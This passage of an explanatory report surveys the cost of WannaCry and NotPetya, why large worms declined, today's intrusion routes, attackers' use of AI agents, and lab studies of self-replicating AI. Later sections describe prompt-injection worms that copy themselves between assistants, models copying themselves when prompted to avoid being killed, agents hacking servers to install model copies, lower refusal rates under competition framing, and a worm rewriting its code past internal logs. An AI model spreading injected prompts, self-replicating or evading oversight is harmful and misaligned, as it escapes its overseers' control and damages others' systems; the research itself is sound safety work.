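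The evidence on WannaCry's cost is thinner. Halstead and Righetti got an upper figure of $4 billion by assuming that each of its 230,000 infections cost as much as a NotPetya infection, about $17,000. This is probably too high, because WannaCry did less damage to each machine. They got a lower figure of roughly $1 billion by taking a study that put the cost to English hospitals at about £6 million and scaling it up to the whole NHS and then to the world, but they have little confidence in the assumptions behind it. An earlier estimate by the British health department put the NHS's costs at £92 million, about fifteen times the hospital figure, so even for the best-studied victim the cost is uncertain by more than a factor of ten.

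### Could the damage have reached $100 billion?

Halstead and Righetti argue that modest changes would have made WannaCry and NotPetya far more damaging. WannaCry's developers could have left out the kill switch. NotPetya's developers could have let it use EternalBlue to jump between networks, as WannaCry did. Either group could have attacked a flaw that had no patch. Halstead and Righetti estimate the resulting damage in several ways.

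Halstead and Righetti start with WannaCry, whose infections were doubling about every 1.2 hours when Hutchins registered the address. Eight more hours at that rate would have brought the total to 24 million machines and, at the same cost per machine, $210 billion in damage. Thirteen would have infected every vulnerable computer, at a cost of $3.9 trillion. They consider the higher results implausible, because the worm would have slowed as it ran out of targets and people would have had time to disconnect and patch.

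The assumption of a constant growth rate is doubtful even for the first few hours. At a doubling time of 1.2 hours, an outbreak grows only 57-fold in seven hours, so WannaCry must have either started on about 4,000 machines or spread faster at first. If it was already slowing down, the extrapolation is too high. Kryptos Logic, the company where Hutchins worked, provided more direct evidence, reporting that the kill switch had blocked 14 to 16 million infections. That count includes repeat infections of the same machines, but it leaves out the computers that the blocked copies would have gone on to infect.

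Halstead and Righetti estimate the damage if NotPetya had hit the whole world as hard as it hit Ukraine. Ukraine's finance minister put the country's loss at 0.5 percent of GDP, an unverified figure, and the same share of world GDP would be $408 billion. Another official said the worm had destroyed 5 percent of Ukraine's computers. The same share worldwide would be 100 million machines, which would cost $50 billion to replace at $500 each. Halstead and Righetti give $25 billion, which does not match their own inputs. The replacement cost also leaves out lost business, which is usually the largest cost.

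They also draw on three 2019 scenarios from the insurance market Lloyd's, in which a ransomware worm spreads by email through 250,000 to 613,000 companies. Lloyd's assumed that the worm would infect about 15 percent of the computers at a typical affected company, a far smaller share than NotPetya infected at its worst-hit victims.

In 2004, Nicholas Weaver and Vern Paxson, who had forecast very fast worms before Slammer, used a similar approach to estimate the cost of the worst worm they considered plausible. They wanted to help governments and companies judge how much to spend on defence. *Researchers Estimate Worst-Case Worm Damage at $50 Billion* (Bekker, 2004) describes their worm as an attack on commonly used Windows services across the United States. Their estimates ranged from $52 billion to $103 billion. Thirteen years later, EternalBlue attacked a Windows service of this kind.

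| Worst case | Machines affected | Damage |
|---|---|---|
| WannaCry, with eight more hours of growth | 24 million | $210 billion |
| NotPetya, Ukraine's reported GDP loss applied worldwide | Not estimated | $408 billion |
| NotPetya, Ukraine's share of destroyed computers applied worldwide | 100 million | $50 billion, for replacements only |
| Lloyd's scenarios | About 30 to 73 million | $85–193 billion |
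| Weaver and Paxson, United States only | Tens of millions | $52–103 billion |

Halstead and Righetti conclude that the worst case in 2017 was on the order of $100 billion. The rough agreement among the estimates in the table gives this figure only limited support, because each estimate multiplies a guess about spread by a guess about cost per machine. Lloyd's figures imply about $2,600 to $2,800 for each infected computer, compared with about $8,700 in the WannaCry extrapolation. At $2,600 each, the 24 million infections in the first row would have caused about $62 billion in damage instead of $210 billion.

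Some of the proposed changes are also more modest than others. Removing the kill switch would have meant deleting a few lines of code. Attacking a flaw with no patch would have required another exploit like EternalBlue, which Halstead and Righetti think could be worth around $10 million at today's prices. They note that a state that owned such an exploit might have preferred to keep it for spying. Attackers gave up little by using the leaked tools, partly because Microsoft had already patched the flaws.

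### Backups, paper and luck

Some network operators thought in 2004 that Weaver and Paxson had overlooked how routine the damage would be. *Worst cast worm damage estimates* points out that some people already rebuilt their Windows computers several times a year, and asks whether a worm would add much to a cost companies had planned for. This is a fair point about a single office, but it is much weaker if tens of millions of PCs fail on the same morning, because technicians and spare machines would run out.

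Repairs are a small part of the damage. In the mildest of the Lloyd's scenarios, cleaning up computers costs $8 billion, while lost productivity and consumption cost $50 billion. Backups and manual work therefore help mainly by shortening the interruption or letting business continue through it, as they did at Maersk. The value of backups is hard to estimate from these scenarios, because the damage per infected company is about $315,000 in the most severe one, where the worm also deletes backup files, and almost the same in the one where it doesn't.

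Halstead and Righetti give two reasons why damage might grow more slowly than infections. A company that has lost 10 percent of its computers may have to stop work, so losing the rest does less additional damage. Once technicians have worked out how to clean one machine, they can use the same method on millions. But damage could also grow faster than infections. The five English hospitals that turned emergency patients away could do so safely because other hospitals nearby were still open. Merck could borrow vaccine because a stockpile existed. If WannaCry had shut most hospitals in a region, there would have been nowhere to send the patients.

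Both resilience and luck kept the damage down, but only resilience can be counted on next time. Staff who can work on paper and backups that a worm cannot reach would protect a hospital or a shipping company again. The luck included the kill switch in WannaCry's code and the power cut in Ghana that saved one of Maersk's servers from NotPetya. The NHS was also lucky that WannaCry struck on a Friday, since most family doctors' practices close at weekends.

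Hutchins was lucky that the address stopped the worm, but it was no accident that a researcher was examining the code within hours. Even without the kill switch, defenders would have had more time than they had against Code Red, whose infections doubled in well under an hour. They could have blocked the file-sharing service at their firewalls and installed the existing patch. That would probably have prevented trillion-dollar losses, though not necessarily losses of tens of billions.

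NotPetya stayed mostly in Ukraine because its creators designed it that way. They had reason to limit its spread, since even the limited version damaged Russian companies. The $100 billion estimate describes the damage a less restrained attacker could have done with the same tools, not how likely such an attacker was to appear. Halstead and Righetti worry about AI partly because it could give similar tools to people who want the damage to be as widespread as possible.

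## Why did large worms become rare, and how do attackers get in now?

An earlier version of Johansmeyer's list of costly attacks, which Halstead and Righetti used, contains 17 worms. Thirteen of them appeared between 1999 and 2004, two more in 2007 and 2008, and none from 2009 until WannaCry and NotPetya in 2017. Large worms became rare because better email filters and automatic patches made them too difficult for most amateurs, and professional criminals earned more by attacking chosen victims. Attackers now mostly get in through an unpatched flaw, a deceived employee, a stolen password or a supplier.

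The list is only a rough guide, because it depends on published damage claims. It leaves out Blaster, for example, which spread between Windows computers in August 2003 without any action by users. But Blaster dates from the same years as most of the entries, so adding it would make the decline steeper.

### The wave of 1999 to 2004

Ten of the thirteen early worms spread at least partly by email. In March 1999 David L. Smith, a programmer in New Jersey, posted a Word document online that contained Melissa. When someone opened the document, a small program inside mailed copies to the first 50 entries in that person's address book. The recipients knew the sender, so many of them opened it too. Melissa reached about 100,000 computers.

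ILOVEYOU followed in May 2000. Onel de Guzman, a student in Manila, disguised it as a love letter in a text file. Windows hid the last part of the file's name, which would have shown that it was a program. The worm mailed itself to everyone in the victim's address book, not only 50 people as Melissa had, and overwrote pictures and other files. Halstead and Righetti put its reach at about 50 million systems. Prosecutors dropped the case against de Guzman because the Philippines had no law against what he had done.

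MyDoom spread in January 2004 through emails that looked like delivery failure notices. It turned about 500,000 computers into a botnet, and nobody has identified its author. Sasser, three months later, spread over the network instead of by email, entering Windows computers through a flaw that Microsoft had patched 17 days earlier. Its author was Sven Jaschan, a German student who had just turned 18. Sasser had no destructive payload, but it made computers restart repeatedly, and Britain's coastguard had to go back to paper maps.

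Histories usually blame this wave on low-skilled individuals. That is probably right, but the evidence is weak. Halstead and Righetti firmly attribute only Melissa, ILOVEYOU and Sasser to such people. They tentatively attribute five others to them, assign one to an organised group, and do not attribute the remaining four.

### What ended the wave

Email filtering fits the timing of the decline in large worms fairly well. Microsoft introduced a new spam filter in 2003 and reported a year later that it stopped more than 90 percent of unwanted mail. A filter can end an outbreak without catching every copy of a worm. Suppose each infected computer mails 50 people and four of them open the attachment, so that every infection causes four more. Blocking 90 percent of the copies cuts this to an average of 0.4 new infections, and the worm dies out, but blocking only half still leaves two, and the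 worm keeps spreading.

Filtering cannot be the whole explanation. MyDoom spread after Microsoft had introduced its filter, and Storm Worm still infected at least a million computers in 2007, largely by email. A filter also does nothing against a worm like Sasser.

Patching helps against worms. Microsoft began releasing patches on a regular schedule in 2003, explicitly in response to worms, and changed the default update settings of Windows XP in 2004. Halstead and Righetti report that the share of XP users with up-to-date software rose from 5 to 90 percent, so the unpatched share fell from 95 to 10 percent. The growth rate of a worm that guesses addresses at random is proportional to the number of vulnerable machines, so a worm that had doubled every hour would now take nine and a half hours to double, which gives people time to respond.

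The 2004 update to Windows XP also switched on a firewall by default, which blocked the incoming connections that Sasser needed, even on an unpatched computer. Because the two changes arrived together, we cannot tell from the decline in worms how much each contributed. Neither stopped worms completely. Conficker infected about 10 million computers through a flaw that already had a patch. When hundreds of millions of people use the same system, the unpatched 10 percent is still a very large target.

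The third explanation is that attackers' main motive shifted from mischief to profit. A large worm is poorly suited to making money because it attracts the police and leaves its owner to negotiate with thousands of poor victims instead of a few rich ones. Conficker spread so widely that it became "too hot to use" for the Ukrainian criminals behind it, according to a journalist whom Halstead and Righetti cite. WannaCry's payment addresses received only about $250,000, or roughly one dollar per infected computer. In targeted attacks, by contrast, North Korean hackers stole $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank and up to $1.5 billion from a cryptocurrency exchange.

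This explains why skilled criminals gave up on large worms, but not why pranksters did. Respondents to Halstead and Righetti's survey estimated that there are about a million hobbyist hackers. Halstead and Righetti think at least one of them would almost certainly release a data-damaging worm within a year if they could. Some early worms were also made for profit. In 2003, SoBig distributed spam and some versions of Mimail stole credit card details.

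The remaining possibility is that worms became too difficult for amateurs to build. *The MalSource Dataset* (Calleja et al., 2018) analysed the source code of 456 pieces of malware from 1975 to 2016. Halstead and Righetti interpret the results as showing that the average effort spent on a piece of malware rose from about one person-month in 2000 to about ten in the most recent years studied.

But these are estimates from the code, not records of how long anyone worked. A long program may contain a lot of copied code, and *MASCOT* (2025), which studied a newer collection of 6,032 Windows specimens, found that many were variants of earlier malware. The estimates for individual worms are also a poor guide to how hard it was to break in. MyDoom is estimated at eight person-months and Sasser at two, although Sasser needed a working exploit and MyDoom only needed people to open an attachment.

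The market for exploits provides better evidence. Brokers who buy exploits for governments now offer $1 million to $7 million for the most powerful ones. One broker, Crowdfense, has raised its top offer from $3 million in 2019 to $7 million. EternalBlue gave an attacker full control by itself, but full control of a current system would probably take a chain of three or four exploits. As Halstead and Righetti acknowledge, prices could also have risen because exploits became more profitable to use, but that would not explain the longer chains.

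### The elite-exploit bottleneck

Halstead and Righetti conclude from this history that the need for an elite exploit is now the main obstacle to a large data-damaging worm. A worm that needs people to click on something spreads slowly, which gives defenders time to warn them. A worm without high-level control of a computer may be unable to destroy backups, and one that doesn't exploit a flaw in widely used software runs out of targets.

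Halstead and Righetti's strongest evidence is the leak of the NSA's tools, which worked as a natural experiment. After eight years without a major worm, different developers released WannaCry, EternalRocks and NotPetya within eleven weeks of the leak. The other parts of such a worm cost far less than the exploit. A ransomware payload similar to WannaCry's sells for about $1,000, while Halstead and Righetti estimate that an elite exploit costs between $100,000 and $1 million to develop. They also point out that if tens of thousands of individual hackers could write elite exploits, the supply would have driven prices down.

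Known elite exploits are rare too. Halstead and Righetti used an AI model to search Google's database of zero-days that attackers had used, and counted about four from 2020 to 2024 and about five in 2025. Their developers were the United States and its allies, companies that sell spyware to governments, and one prize-winning security researcher. The count is preliminary and excludes any exploit that nobody has caught in use.

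However, the leak is weaker evidence than it appears, because Russia probably had elite exploits of its own, in which case the leak gave it no new ability. Halstead and Righetti answer that elite exploits must be scarce either way if even states are reluctant to use them.

WannaCry and NotPetya both came from states. The leaked exploit code they used was available to everyone, yet no lone hacker caused comparable damage with it before most computers had the patch. Even the professionals who wrote WannaCry made serious mistakes. The steps other than building the exploit must therefore be fairly hard as well. Halstead and Righetti estimate that a typical professional hacker working alone has a 0.1 percent chance of building an elite exploit within a year. If the same hacker already had an exploit, they estimate only an 8 percent chance of completing the other steps.

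Another Windows flaw, BlueKeep, supports this doubt. Attackers could exploit it without any action by the victim. Microsoft patched it in May 2019, but hundreds of thousands of computers on the open internet were still vulnerable when working exploit code became public that September. No large worm followed, perhaps because the public code often crashed the computers it attacked, which made it too unreliable to be much use in a worm.

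The argument also applies only to current conditions. Only five of the 17 worms on the list used an elite exploit. ILOVEYOU spread without one because people opened attachments and filters let them through. Someone who finds a different weakness that is as common today could also spread a worm without an elite exploit.

### How attackers get in now

Most attackers do not need anything like EternalBlue. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) covers incidents from November 2024 to October 2025, which the American telecommunications company gathered from police forces, insurers and forensic firms. Verizon's *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026) reports more than 22,000 confirmed breaches, meaning cases in which data reached someone unauthorised. In *M-Trends 2026*, Kutscher (2026) summarised a separate annual study by Mandiant, a Google company that investigates break-ins for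 its clients. SecurityWeek reported Mandiant's figures for break-ins to cloud services, where companies store data on a provider's computers.

| Attack route | Verizon, all breaches | Kutscher, all intrusions | SecurityWeek, cloud intrusions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting a vulnerability | 31% | 32% | 6% |
| Phishing (email only in the Mandiant figures) | 16% | 6% | 15% |
| Deceiving someone in conversation, often by telephone | 6% | 11% | 23% |

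Phishing means sending a deceptive message to get a password or persuade someone to run a program. In the telephone version, the attacker might call a company's help desk, pretend to be an employee who has lost a phone, and ask for a new login. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Executive Edition* (2026) reports that email phishing fell from 14 percent of intrusions in 2024 to 6 percent in 2025, and explains that automatic filters are much less effective against a live conversation. Filters seem to have led attackers to use the telephone instead, much as they once made email worms impractical.

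Attackers used stolen passwords or other credentials to get in in 13 percent of the breaches Verizon studied. Credentials had been the most common route until this edition, but part of the fall comes from a change in counting. TechTarget notes that Verizon now lists conversational deception, at 6 percent, separately from the misuse of credentials. Adding all of it back would bring the total to 19 percent, still well below the share for exploited vulnerabilities.

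The rankings depend on whose cases an analyst counts. Cisco Talos, which also investigates break-ins, found that phishing was the most common route in early 2026, accounting for more than a third of the cases in which Talos could identify the route. Mandiant's clients can afford an expensive investigation, so small businesses are probably under-represented in its figures.

Both large studies rank vulnerabilities first among the ways attackers get in, even though major worms are rare. Most of these vulnerabilities are not suitable for a worm like WannaCry. Attackers often use them one organisation at a time, against equipment that faces the internet, such as the devices that let staff connect from home. A flaw in one model of such a device can let criminals into a few hundred companies without giving them a way to reach the millions of PCs behind those devices.

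Many of the vulnerabilities that attackers exploit already have patches. The American cybersecurity agency CISA keeps a list of flaws that attackers are known to be using, and Verizon found that organisations had fully fixed only 26 percent of them in 2025, down from 38 percent a year earlier. The median time to fully fix one rose from 32 to 43 days. Security Point Break's *The 5 Biggest Shifts in Verizon’s 2026 DBIR* (2026) points out that organisations were patching more than before. They fell behind because the typical organisation had 50 percent more of these critical flaws to fix.

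Faster patching would not have stopped every attack. Kutscher reports that attackers now begin using a vulnerability an average of seven days before its patch appears. A few zero-days that went unnoticed for months could heavily skew that average, so most victims may still have had a patch available. But because some attacks begin before a patch exists, even a company that patches on the first day needs other defences.

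Attackers increasingly get in through suppliers. Verizon found that third parties, such as software vendors and contractors, were involved in 48 percent of breaches, a share 60 percent higher than the year before. This category overlaps with the routes above, because an attacker may use a stolen password to enter the supplier first. NotPetya reached its victims through a supplier in 2017, but most criminals who use this method now want to steal data or demand a ransom.

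Criminals also divide the work. Some specialise in breaking in and pass the access to others, who install ransomware. Mandiant found that 30 percent of ransomware cases in 2025 began with a break-in of this kind. The median time between the break-in and the handover fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, because the first group now often installs the second group's tools during the break-in. This arrangement gives a ransomware gang some of a worm's reach while still letting it choose whom to extort.

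### Why most possible attacks never happen

Most people have poor passwords but suffer no serious loss in a typical year, even though security advice often assumes that an attacker needs only one weak point and that every weak point will eventually attract an attacker. Microsoft researchers Dinei Florêncio and Cormac Herley tried to explain why in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011).

Their answer is that someone who attacks for profit on a large scale pays for every attempt but earns only from the successful ones. If *p* is the chance that an attempt succeeds, *g* the average gain from a success and *c* the cost of an attempt, the attack makes money only when:

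*p* × *g* > *c*

Florêncio and Herley give the example of bank customers who use their dog's name as a password. Suppose one customer in 100 does this, and a thief can get $200 from each of their accounts. The average attempt then brings in $2. If finding out a dog's name takes $2.50 worth of someone's time, the thief loses an average of 50 cents per customer, even if the successful attacks look easy afterwards. Thieves who all choose the same easy attack also have to share the victims, which lowers *g* further.

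Taking money out of a bank account is often harder than getting into it. In a later paper, Florêncio and Herley argued that bank fraud depends less on the supply of stolen passwords than on finding people who will receive the stolen money and pass it on, because banks can reverse transfers and trace the recipients.

The model explains little about spies, who may spend heavily on one official's email, or about people like Jaschan, who didn't want money. Worms also differ from other attacks in the model because once a worm exists, each extra victim costs its author almost nothing, so *c* is close to zero. The worm's income has to cover the large initial cost of the exploit, and WannaCry's one dollar per computer shows how little a badly designed worm can collect.

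The inequality also helps in thinking about automation. If software could find the dogs' names for ten cents each, the same attack would earn $1.90 per customer, even if the bank's defences and the thief's skill stayed the same.

### Mirai and Shai-Hulud

Two later worms spread widely without a sophisticated exploit, because each targeted an area that the defences of the 2000s did not cover. The first, Mirai, appeared in August 2016 and attacked internet-connected cameras, video recorders and home routers. It tried about 60 factory-default combinations of user name and password. These devices had no email to filter and rarely updated themselves, and few of their owners had ever changed the password.

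*Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis et al., 2017) found that Mirai infected about 65,000 devices in its first 20 hours and about 600,000 at its peak. Infections doubled about every 75 minutes at first, a slower rate than Code Red's. Three young Americans created Mirai, rented out the botnet and used it to knock rival Minecraft game servers offline. One of them published the code, and other people made their own versions. In October 2016 a Mirai botnet flooded Dyn, a company that helped browsers find websites, with traffic. For several hours, users in much of the eastern United States could not reach Twitter, Netflix and other large sites.

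Shai-Hulud, named after the giant sandworms in the novel *Dune*, appeared in September 2025 in npm, a public library of ready-made software packages. Programmers download packages from npm to avoid writing common functions themselves, and many of those packages depend on others. The worm spread through the programmers who maintain them:

1. A programmer installed an infected package, and the worm ran on that person's computer.
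2. It searched the computer for passwords and access keys and posted what it found online.
3. If one of the keys allowed the programmer to publish on npm, the worm added itself to that person's other packages and released them as new versions.
4. Anyone who installed one of the new versions started the process again.

Within about ten days, CISA put the number of affected packages at more than 500. A second version in November spread to hundreds more and tried to delete the user's files if it found nothing to steal. Like Cohen's experimental virus in the 1980s, Shai-Hulud used only permissions that people already had, so there was no programming flaw to patch. Its weakness, which email worms lacked, was that every copy had to pass through npm. GitHub, which runs the library, could remove the infected packages centrally, and it then announced stricter rules for the keys used to publish packages.

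Neither worm disproves Halstead and Righetti's argument, which is about worms that damage data on very many machines. Mirai did not destroy its victims' files, and Shai-Hulud reached far fewer computers than WannaCry. But the second version of Shai-Hulud carried a destructive payload and could spread without an elite exploit. The bottleneck therefore depends partly on how well npm and similar services control who can publish.

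### How criminals and states use AI

Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, concluded with moderate confidence that a language model had written part of the first version of Shai-Hulud, because the code contained comments and emoji typical of such models. That is a guess based on style, and even if it is right, the author may have been able to write the code without AI.

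AI companies have more direct evidence, because they can see what people ask their models to do. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), a report from Claude's developer, Anthropic, describes operations that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. A Russian espionage group ran one of them, targeting more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. The group usually got in through a form of phishing that misused the genuine sign-in process of cloud email services. It used AI agents, models that can carry out a series of actions by themselves, to register web domains, send the emails and watch for victims. When a security product detected the group's malware, the agents altered and rebuilt it until the product no longer detected it.

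Other cases involved suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal network that steals data and threatens to publish it. One of them downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched their code for passwords and keys developers had left there by mistake. In another case, an attacker went from one stolen developer key to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. A third attacker collected login tokens for more than 40 companies in about 34 hours, and AI agents did nearly all the work.

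Both the spies and the criminals used familiar attack routes, which supports the common claim that AI mostly speeds up steps attackers already know. Some larger samples also support it. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned between March 2025 and March 2026. It found that 69 percent had used AI to develop malware or other tools, and only 6.5 percent had used it to move from one computer to another inside a victim's network. Verizon reports that most AI-assisted malware used well-known techniques, with a median of 55 existing examples of the same technique. Less than 2.5 percent of the observations involved a technique with one known example or none.

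Anthropic supplied some of the results behind Verizon's AI figures, so they are not an independent check. Mandiant's evidence is more independent because it comes from investigating victims. Kutscher writes that attackers were using AI to work faster, and that some malware queried a language model while running, to avoid detection. But Mandiant did not consider 2025 a year when breaches were "the direct result of AI", and traced the vast majority to ordinary human and organisational failures.

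AI is also a poor explanation for the rise in exploited vulnerabilities in Verizon's figures. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) points out that the breaches happened before the recent surge in AI-assisted searches for flaws. Slow patching is a simpler explanation. Verizon's press release *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) does warn, however, that AI is cutting the time attackers need to exploit a known flaw from months to hours.

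The two sources may disagree less than they appear to, because they cover different periods. Mandiant's cases are from 2025, and almost all of Anthropic's are from 2026. Even within Guru and colleagues' sample, the share of accounts they rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33 percent in the first six months to 56 percent in the second, as more people used AI inside networks they had already entered. They devised the rating themselves and acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the increase.

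The method behind the claim that attackers' steps are familiar also misses one kind of change. Guru and colleagues matched all 13,873 actions they observed to a standard catalogue of attack techniques, but the catalogue has no entry for an AI agent that chooses the next step without a person. A state spy team and an autonomous program could therefore receive identical descriptions. The most dangerous account in the sample, which belonged to a suspected state group that Anthropic stopped in 2025, used 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts each used. It stood out because an agent linked those techniques and carried out most of the attack.

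Anthropic goes further and claims that attackers no longer need to be sophisticated to carry out sophisticated attacks. Its Russian case supports this only weakly, because the group appears to be Midnight Blizzard, which was highly skilled long before it used Claude. The criminal cases are more persuasive. The person who searched the 1.8 million apps made a beginner's mistake by leaving the address of their own server exposed. But an ordinary scanning program found the keys in that case, and nobody knows how much the same person would have achieved without AI. Anthropic also chose its cases because they were notable, so they cannot show how common such attacks are.

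The claim that attackers use familiar steps is therefore mostly right about how they get in, but AI's effect on harm could still be large. In Florêncio and Herley's terms, an agent that does a day's work for a few dollars lowers *c*, the cost of an attack, so some victims who were never worth a criminal's time become profitable. Rebuilding malware automatically also weakens defence, because attackers who once needed days of work to get around a new detection rule may now need very little.

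## What have self-replicating AI programs done so far?

In laboratory tests, AI programs have broken into computers, copied themselves there and then attacked others. There appears to be no confirmed case of one spreading this way in the real world. The tests differ mainly in what the program copies, which can be a short piece of text, a whole AI model, or the files that tell an AI agent how to behave. What it copies determines how large each copy is, where it can run and who can stop it.

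### Prompts that copy themselves

The smallest thing that can spread is a prompt, the text that someone gives an AI model as instructions. Stav Cohen, Ron Bitton and Ben Nassi described one in *Here Comes the AI Worm* (2024) and named it Morris II, after the Morris worm of 1988. They hid the prompt in an email. When an AI assistant replied to the email, it copied the prompt into its reply, and the recipient's assistant then did the same. The prompt could also make an assistant leak personal data. The researchers tested it on email assistants they had built themselves.

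Morris II spread from one correspondent to the next, much as the Christmas Tree program did in 1987, but nobody had to run a program. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) points out that the AI model in such a worm is mainly the place where it spreads, not the attacker. The worm's prompt cannot look for a new way into a computer. It reaches only people whose assistants handle messages without supervision, and the company that runs the assistant can filter it out for everyone at once.

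The ClawWorm demonstration of March 2026 targeted OpenClaw rather than email assistants. OpenClaw is an open-source AI agent that runs on its owner's computer and exchanges messages with other agents. In a test network, one message could change an agent's saved instructions, so the worm survived a restart and spread to agents that the infected agent exchanged messages with later. An infected OpenClaw agent can do more than send harmful emails, as an infected email assistant can, because it can do whatever its owner has allowed it to do on the computer.

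### Copying a whole model

An AI model consists mostly of a large file of numbers, called weights or parameters. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and run it without the developer's supervision, so a worm could carry such a model from one computer to another. Each new computer would need enough memory to hold the model and normally also a GPU, the type of chip that data centres use for AI, to run it at a useful speed.

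In 2025, Black, Stickland and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute wrote RepliBench, a set of 86 tasks that separately test the steps of self-replication: obtaining computing power, getting a model's weights out of its developer's systems, setting up a copy and keeping it running. They judged that five leading models posed no credible threat of self-replication, though the models succeeded at many of the steps and were improving fast.

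Xudong Pan and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai tested 32 models, and 11 copied themselves after receiving prompts such as "prevent yourself from being killed", according to WIRED's *AI Worms and Viruses Are Coming* (2026). One model with 32 billion parameters succeeded in 70 percent of attempts. But Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, note that the Fudan team had given that model access to the computer it copied itself to, whereas a worm has to break in first.

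### Breaking in, then copying

Air and colleagues at the research group Palisade tested whether an AI agent could also break into the machine it copied a model to. They told the agent to attack a named web server, find the login details stored there and install a working AI model on the machine. Each server had one easy flaw, which the agent had to discover without help. A run counted as a success if the new copy of the model answered requests.

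| Model running the agent | Model it copied | Runs, excluding refusals | Took full control of the server | Produced a working copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 36 | 100% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 37 | 100% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 36 | 97% | 81% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Itself | 47 | 64% | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | 48 | 58% | 33% |

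The rise from 6 to 81 percent took only nine months, and it is too large to be chance even with 36 runs per model. The later versions were better at ordinary system administration, such as transferring very large files and getting software to work on an unfamiliar machine. The rise is not evidence that they were better at hacking, because Opus 4 already took control of the server in every run. Opus 4 usually failed at the next step, moving the weights across, which it managed in only 8 of 36 runs.

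The Claude models also did not copy themselves, because their weights are on company servers that the agent cannot reach. The researchers instead had them copy Qwen, an open-weight model from China. The two Qwen rows are therefore better evidence of self-replication, although their success rates are lower. The smaller Qwen model, with 27 billion parameters, did better at this task than the larger one, and it ran on a single GPU that rents for $1 to $2 an hour.

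These percentages leave out the runs in which a model refused. Qwen3.5-122B refused 77 times in 124 runs and produced a working copy in only 7 percent of all runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 made a working copy in 33 percent of the runs it did not refuse and 15 percent of all runs. Air and colleagues have good reason to exclude refusals when estimating what an attacker could do, because the models refused less when the researchers presented the task as a competition or a safety test, and someone with the weights of an open-weight model can retrain it not to refuse.

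In a further test, the copies had to continue the attack. The researchers rented four computers in Canada, the United States, Finland and India and gave one instruction to Qwen3.6-27B on the first. The model broke into the second computer and installed a copy of itself there. That copy did the same to the third, and the next copy did the same to the fourth. Each computer they attacked had a different security flaw. The model reached the fourth computer in 2 hours and 41 minutes, and the researchers then stopped the test.

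This chain shows that a copy can make further copies, but not that it will do so reliably. In separate tests, Qwen3.5-122B succeeded 19 percent of the time on the first machine, 9 percent on the second and 6 percent on the third. At those rates, with a single attempt at each machine, about one chain in a thousand would get through all three.

Air and colleagues at Palisade acknowledge that their targets were easy. The servers had no security software and stored login details in places where real servers rarely keep them. The researchers also told the agent which server to attack. Outside a laboratory, a worm carrying one of these models would have to find servers that have suitable GPUs, accept connections from the internet and contain a flaw it can exploit. The researchers think finding such servers is probably the main obstacle, but they did not test this step.

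### A week on a test network

Even an unreliable program can spread widely if it keeps trying. Guan and colleagues, most of them at the University of Toronto and the Vector Institute, tested this with an AI worm on an isolated network of 33 virtual machines that imitated a company's servers, office computers and smart devices. They planted at least one known weakness on each machine. Some were programming flaws, including the one that EternalBlue exploits, and others were mistakes such as default passwords. The worm used an open-weight model from 2025 that fits on one GPU.

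The team released the worm from one machine and left it alone for seven days, and repeated this 15 times. The averages were:

- It correctly identified 31.3 weaknesses.
- It took full control of 23.1 machines, or 70 percent of the network.
- It started a working copy of itself on 20.4 machines, or 62 percent.

The second figure, 23.1, is 73.8 percent of the 31.3 weaknesses identified. The paper's summary mistakenly gives it as 73.8 percent of the network, and some press reports repeat the mistake.

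Only 44 percent of attempts to take over a machine succeeded. In most failures, the model chose a sensible attack but wrote faulty code for it. The worm still reached most of the network because other copies later retried the same machines, often in a different way. Copies also shared the passwords they found. The longest chains of copies reached a seventh generation.

The model kept making errors when it tried to install the worm on a new machine, so the researchers wrote tools that handled the most common steps. With those tools, 88 percent of takeovers led to a working copy. This result supports Guan and colleagues' conclusion that the software around a model matters as much as the model, and that tests of a model alone can therefore miss what an attacker could do with it. It also means that an attacker needs considerable skill, since a team of specialists built this software and has not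 released it.

The main runs also did not test whether the worm could carry its own model. The team had too few GPUs to put one in every simulated machine meant to have one, so all copies of the worm used a shared pool. The researchers acknowledge that this may have made the worm spread faster than it would from a single machine. In a separate test with real GPUs, the worm installed its model and started a copy in 22 of 32 attempts (69 percent).

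The worm could also use flaws that nobody knew about when its model was trained. It gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts on three machines with flaws made public in April and May 2026, after it received the published descriptions of those flaws. WannaCry and NotPetya struck months after Microsoft released its patch. A worm that can read about a flaw and attack it within days would leave owners much less time to patch.

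The worm used no zero-days, so patches existed for the programming flaws it exploited, and better passwords and settings would have dealt with most of the other weaknesses. A single patch would have stopped Slammer but not this worm, and in that sense the headline of a Live Science article on the experiment, "You can't patch your way out of it", is right (Page, 2026). The article adds that not all experts saw a reason to panic.

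Several times, the worm changed its own code after an attack had failed, so the researchers could not rely on safeguards or logs inside the infected machines. Instead, they had to block outside connections from the computers that hosted the virtual machines and check each infection independently.

### Cheap devices

The Palisade and Toronto worms both needed GPUs, which few internet-connected machines have. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (2026), Zhou and Freeman of Anthropic examined whether a worm could instead use devices such as smart ovens and television boxes. Mirai had already shown in 2016 how poorly owners protect such devices. Zhou and Freeman used several separate experiments to argue that small models might be capable enough within months.

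In one experiment, the researchers bought 15 off-brand Android television boxes for about $55 each and ran a 26-billion-parameter model across them. No box had enough memory for the whole model, so each held a part. The setup worked but produced only 0.39 tokens (short pieces of text) per second, or roughly 18 words a minute. The researchers set up the boxes themselves, according to 华尔街见闻's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), a Chinese news report on the work.

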